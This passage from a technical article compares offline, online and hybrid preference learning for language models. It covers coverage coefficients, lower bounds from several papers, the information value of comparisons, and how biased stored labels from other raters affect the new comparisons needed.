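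Λ can differ greatly between problems with the same d_hyb. Suppose the stored data cover 80 of 100 directions evenly. If the best policy's features lie within those 80 and have length 1, then Λ² is 80, and a pessimistic offline learner needs about 8,000/ε² stored comparisons and no new ones. If the best policy uses one of the missing directions, Λ is infinite and no amount of stored data is enough. Since d_hyb is 20 in both cases, a developer can't use it to tell whether any new comparisons are needed without also knowing something about the best policy.

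Both lower bounds also assume a KL weight β of zero, so they apply when the penalty is weak relative to the target accuracy. Earlier results showed that with a fixed β, offline and online losses eventually fall like 1/n and 1/T.

The paper's abstract mentions "matching lower bounds", but the paper proves none for hybrid learners. Nobody has therefore shown that d · d_hyb/ε² new comparisons are necessary, and the third row of the table above shows that they sometimes aren't. Solving the upper bound for T also gives a factor of R²e^(4R), which is about 55 at R = 1. With d = 100, the proved hybrid requirement would then be below d²/ε² only if d_hyb were 1, even ignoring the other constants.

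### When combining the two gains nothing

Researchers had already studied hybrid learning with ordinary numeric rewards, and one of the first results was discouraging. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, consider a task with H steps, S states and A actions. The learner has a reference policy whose coverage coefficient for the best policy is C. In each episode it can run the reference policy or any other policy. They prove that on some problem every learner, however adaptively it explores, needs at least on the order of

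H³ · S · min{C, A} / ε²

episodes. Running only the reference policy and learning offline from the result takes H³SC/ε². Ignoring the reference policy and exploring from scratch takes H³SA/ε². In the worst case, then, the best plan is whichever of the two is cheaper, and no mixture improves on it by more than logarithms and constants. With 10 actions, a reference policy with C = 3 cuts the cost to about a third, and one with C = 50 is useless.

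In the 100-kinds example, stored data for 80 kinds reduced the new comparisons from 2,300 to 460. This is consistent with the result of Xie and colleagues because they count every episode, including those from the reference policy. By that count, the hybrid learner also uses 2,300 comparisons, 1,840 stored and 460 new. Hybrid learning helps when the stored comparisons already exist or cost less than new ones.

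A single prompt illustrates the hard case behind a factor of min{C, A}. If the reference policy picks evenly among C unrelated responses, one of which is better than the others by a little more than ε, any learner has to try most of them on the order of 1/ε² times.

The lower bound is consistent with the two-batch scheme described earlier, in which coverage adds a term to the number of comparisons instead of multiplying 1/ε². The first batch of that scheme takes on the order of D²/β² comparisons. If β shrinks to ε, this becomes D²/ε², so the coverage measure D² multiplies 1/ε².

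Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, reach a similar conclusion for one-step problems. If the learner knows the coverage coefficient, combining offline and online data has no worst-case benefit over using only the better of the two.

### Stored data as a head start

A later analysis makes the exchange rate between stored and new data explicit. In Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, the learner adds the stored data to everything it collects and explores optimistically. At the end it outputs the policy with the best pessimistic value. For linear rewards in one-step problems, its loss is of order

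d / √(n/C + T),

up to logarithms, so n stored observations are worth n/C new ones. Their C compares how uncertain the dataset leaves the best policy's value with how uncertain it leaves the value of the policy that produced the data. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs n/C + T to be about 10,000. A stored dataset of 50,000 then leaves this much to collect:

| C | Worth of the stored data | New observations needed |
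|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 500 | 9,500 |
| infinite | 0 | 10,000 |

Huang, Li and colleagues also prove that any hybrid learner has, on some problem, a loss of at least the order of 1/√(n/C + T). Since n/C + T is at most twice the larger term, using both sources lowers this bound by at most a factor of √2 compared with using the better one alone. This fits the limit that Xie and colleagues found.

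A single coefficient hides the savings from partial coverage. In the 100-kinds example the best policy needs all 100 kinds, so C is infinite as soon as one is missing. The formula then gives the learner no credit for the 80 kinds it already knows. To get that credit, a bound has to treat the covered and uncovered parts of the problem separately. RAFT, an algorithm that another group published in 2023, has such a bound. In the summary by Huang, Li and colleagues, its loss is of order

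√(C_off/(n + T)) + √(C_on/T),

where C_off describes the part of the problem that the stored data cover and C_on the part the learner has to explore. If we take these to be 80 and 20 in the example, a large dataset reduces the new observations needed to about a fifth. The drawback, which Huang, Li and colleagues point out, is that the two coefficients are hard to compute.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2023) earlier proved a bound in the single-coefficient form, where C covers all policies. Tan and co-authors (2024) studied linear problems with many steps and, according to Bose and colleagues, placed no explicit condition on the quality of the stored data. Xie and colleagues also found a gain from partial coverage. When the reference policy covers the best policy only up to a certain step, their hybrid algorithm in some cases needs fewer episodes than either a purely offline or a purely online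 method.

The right stored data also depend on the goal. For a good final policy, the data should cover the best policy. For low regret during learning, Huang, Li and colleagues show that the data should cover suboptimal policies, because the learner otherwise has to try them to rule them out. In their simulations, data from the optimal policy gave the best final policy but little or no reduction in regret. In one task with several steps, a learner with these data did slightly worse than one with no stored data, because its optimistic exploration favored actions missing from the dataset.

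A developer who can run only a few online rounds may do better to keep the policy that a pessimistic method selects from the stored data. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) formalizes this by treating that policy as a safe baseline and also measuring regret against it.

### From scores to comparisons

Bose and colleagues use a simulation from earlier work to extend lower bounds for scores to comparisons. If we add independent Gumbel noise to the rewards of two responses, the first noisy reward exceeds the second with probability exactly σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Two noisy scores are therefore enough to simulate one comparison. So if no learner succeeds with 2N such scores, no learner succeeds with N comparisons, whether stored, new or both.

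The offline bound of Li and colleagues allows only noise with light tails, so it doesn't directly cover Gumbel noise, which has a heavier tail. The proof is easy to extend, though, because such proofs depend on how well one observation distinguishes two nearby rewards, and a small difference is about as hard to detect under Gumbel noise as under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Scheid and colleagues also proved the d/√T bound directly for comparisons.

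The bound of Xie and colleagues carries over less well. They assume deterministic rewards, and the main difficulty in their problems is learning how actions change the state. This difficulty doesn't arise with a language model because the result of adding a word to a text is known. Only the one-step argument about C equally plausible responses applies, and it also works for comparisons.

Upper bounds for scores don't carry over unchanged to comparisons, because one comparison is less informative than two scores. The table shows how many comparisons of a pair it takes to estimate its reward gap as precisely as scoring each response once, if each score has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

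| Reward gap | The better response wins | Comparisons per pair of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 75 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 11,000 |

The number of online comparisons needed depends on how much the compared responses differ in reward. Theorem 4's factor R²e^(4R) assumes the worst case for every comparison, and at R = 5 it is about 12 billion. A hybrid learner can choose new pairs that are close in reward, where labels are most informative, but it can't change the stored pairs. If the dataset compares a strong model's answers with a weak model's, and their rewards typically differ by 5, each comparison gives about 1/38 as much information as one between responses with nearly equal rewards. The count of missing comparisons should weight each comparison by its information, but d_hyb depends only on feature differences.

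### Stored labels from other people

So far the old and new labels have followed the same reward, but stored comparisons often come from people with other tastes or instructions, or from an older reward model. In the jumper example, suppose the stored raters like short answers and prefer y₂ (blot and rinse) to y₃ (which adds a cleaner) 60% of the time, while current users prefer y₃ 73% of the time. With 10,000 stored comparisons of this pair, a learner that pools all the labels needs about 4,300 new ones before y₃ has won more than half of the total. A learner that discards the stored data needs 23 new comparisons to identify y₃ as the preferred answer 99% of the time.

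HPO limits this damage somewhat because each update uses only γ stored comparisons, however large the dataset is. With γ = 500, y₃ would be ahead after about 220 new comparisons of the pair.

The stored data are still useful if the learner knows how far the users can differ from the stored raters. The stored raters' choices correspond to a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of y₂. Suppose the users' gap is within b of that.

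- If b is 0.3, users must also prefer y₂, and the learner needs no new comparisons.
- If b is 0.5, users may prefer y₃, but by at most 0.09. Answering y₂ is good enough for any target above that.
- If b is 1.5, y₃ could be better by more than 1, and the learner has to ask.

Without a bound on how much the offline and online score distributions differ, even an unlimited number of stored labels cannot rule out any online distribution. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* reports that Cheung and Lyu (2024) established tight upper and lower bounds for the case where these distributions differ.

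Measuring the difference between the groups, instead of assuming a bound on it, helps only if the difference has a pattern. For a single pair it doesn't help, because the learner has to estimate the users' gap to find how far it is from the stored gap, and then it no longer needs the stored labels. But if the two groups disagree only about length, the learner can estimate that one difference from new comparisons and correct all the stored labels. The rater model of Agnihotri and colleagues supplies a bound in another way, through the rater's knowledgeability λ.

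Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, show how bias affects regret when all labels arrive online. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the learner's response with one from a reference policy. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones, but its deviations over all K rounds add up to at most ω. Regret here counts lost preference probability instead of lost reward. They prove that every learner has a regret of at least the order of

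max{√(K/M), ω}

on some problem. More sources reduce the first term, which comes from random noise, but not the second.

An example with uninformative labels shows where the second term comes from. Let K = 10,000 and ω = 100, and suppose there are two responses. In one case the first truly beats the reference response 51% of the time and the second 50%, and in the other case the rates are swapped. Every source labels by flipping a coin, which deviates from the true rates by at most 0.01 per round and so stays within the total allowance of 100. The labels look the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which response is better and loses at least 50 in total in one of them. A bias of one percentage point per label can therefore already cause as much loss as the random noise from a single source, and adding sources can't remove it.

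A learner that treats biased labels as unbiased can do much worse. Shi, Liang and colleagues construct a problem on which pooling all the labels leads to regret of at least order ω√K. Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 when ω = 10 and K = 10,000, while the lower bound for the best learner with one source is 100. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons with high uncertainty, so that a few biased labels can't change the estimate much. For linear rewards, when the effect of actions on the state is known, its regret is at most of order d√(K/M) + dω. The bias term is therefore up to d times as large as in the lower bound.

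These results concern labels gathered during learning, but they suggest how to treat an old dataset. If its raters are off by a fixed amount on every comparison, the total deviation grows in proportion to the number of labels, so adding more of their labels doesn't make the dataset less misleading. The algorithm also needs ω or an upper bound on it as input, and its guarantee can fail if the true deviation is larger than the value supplied.
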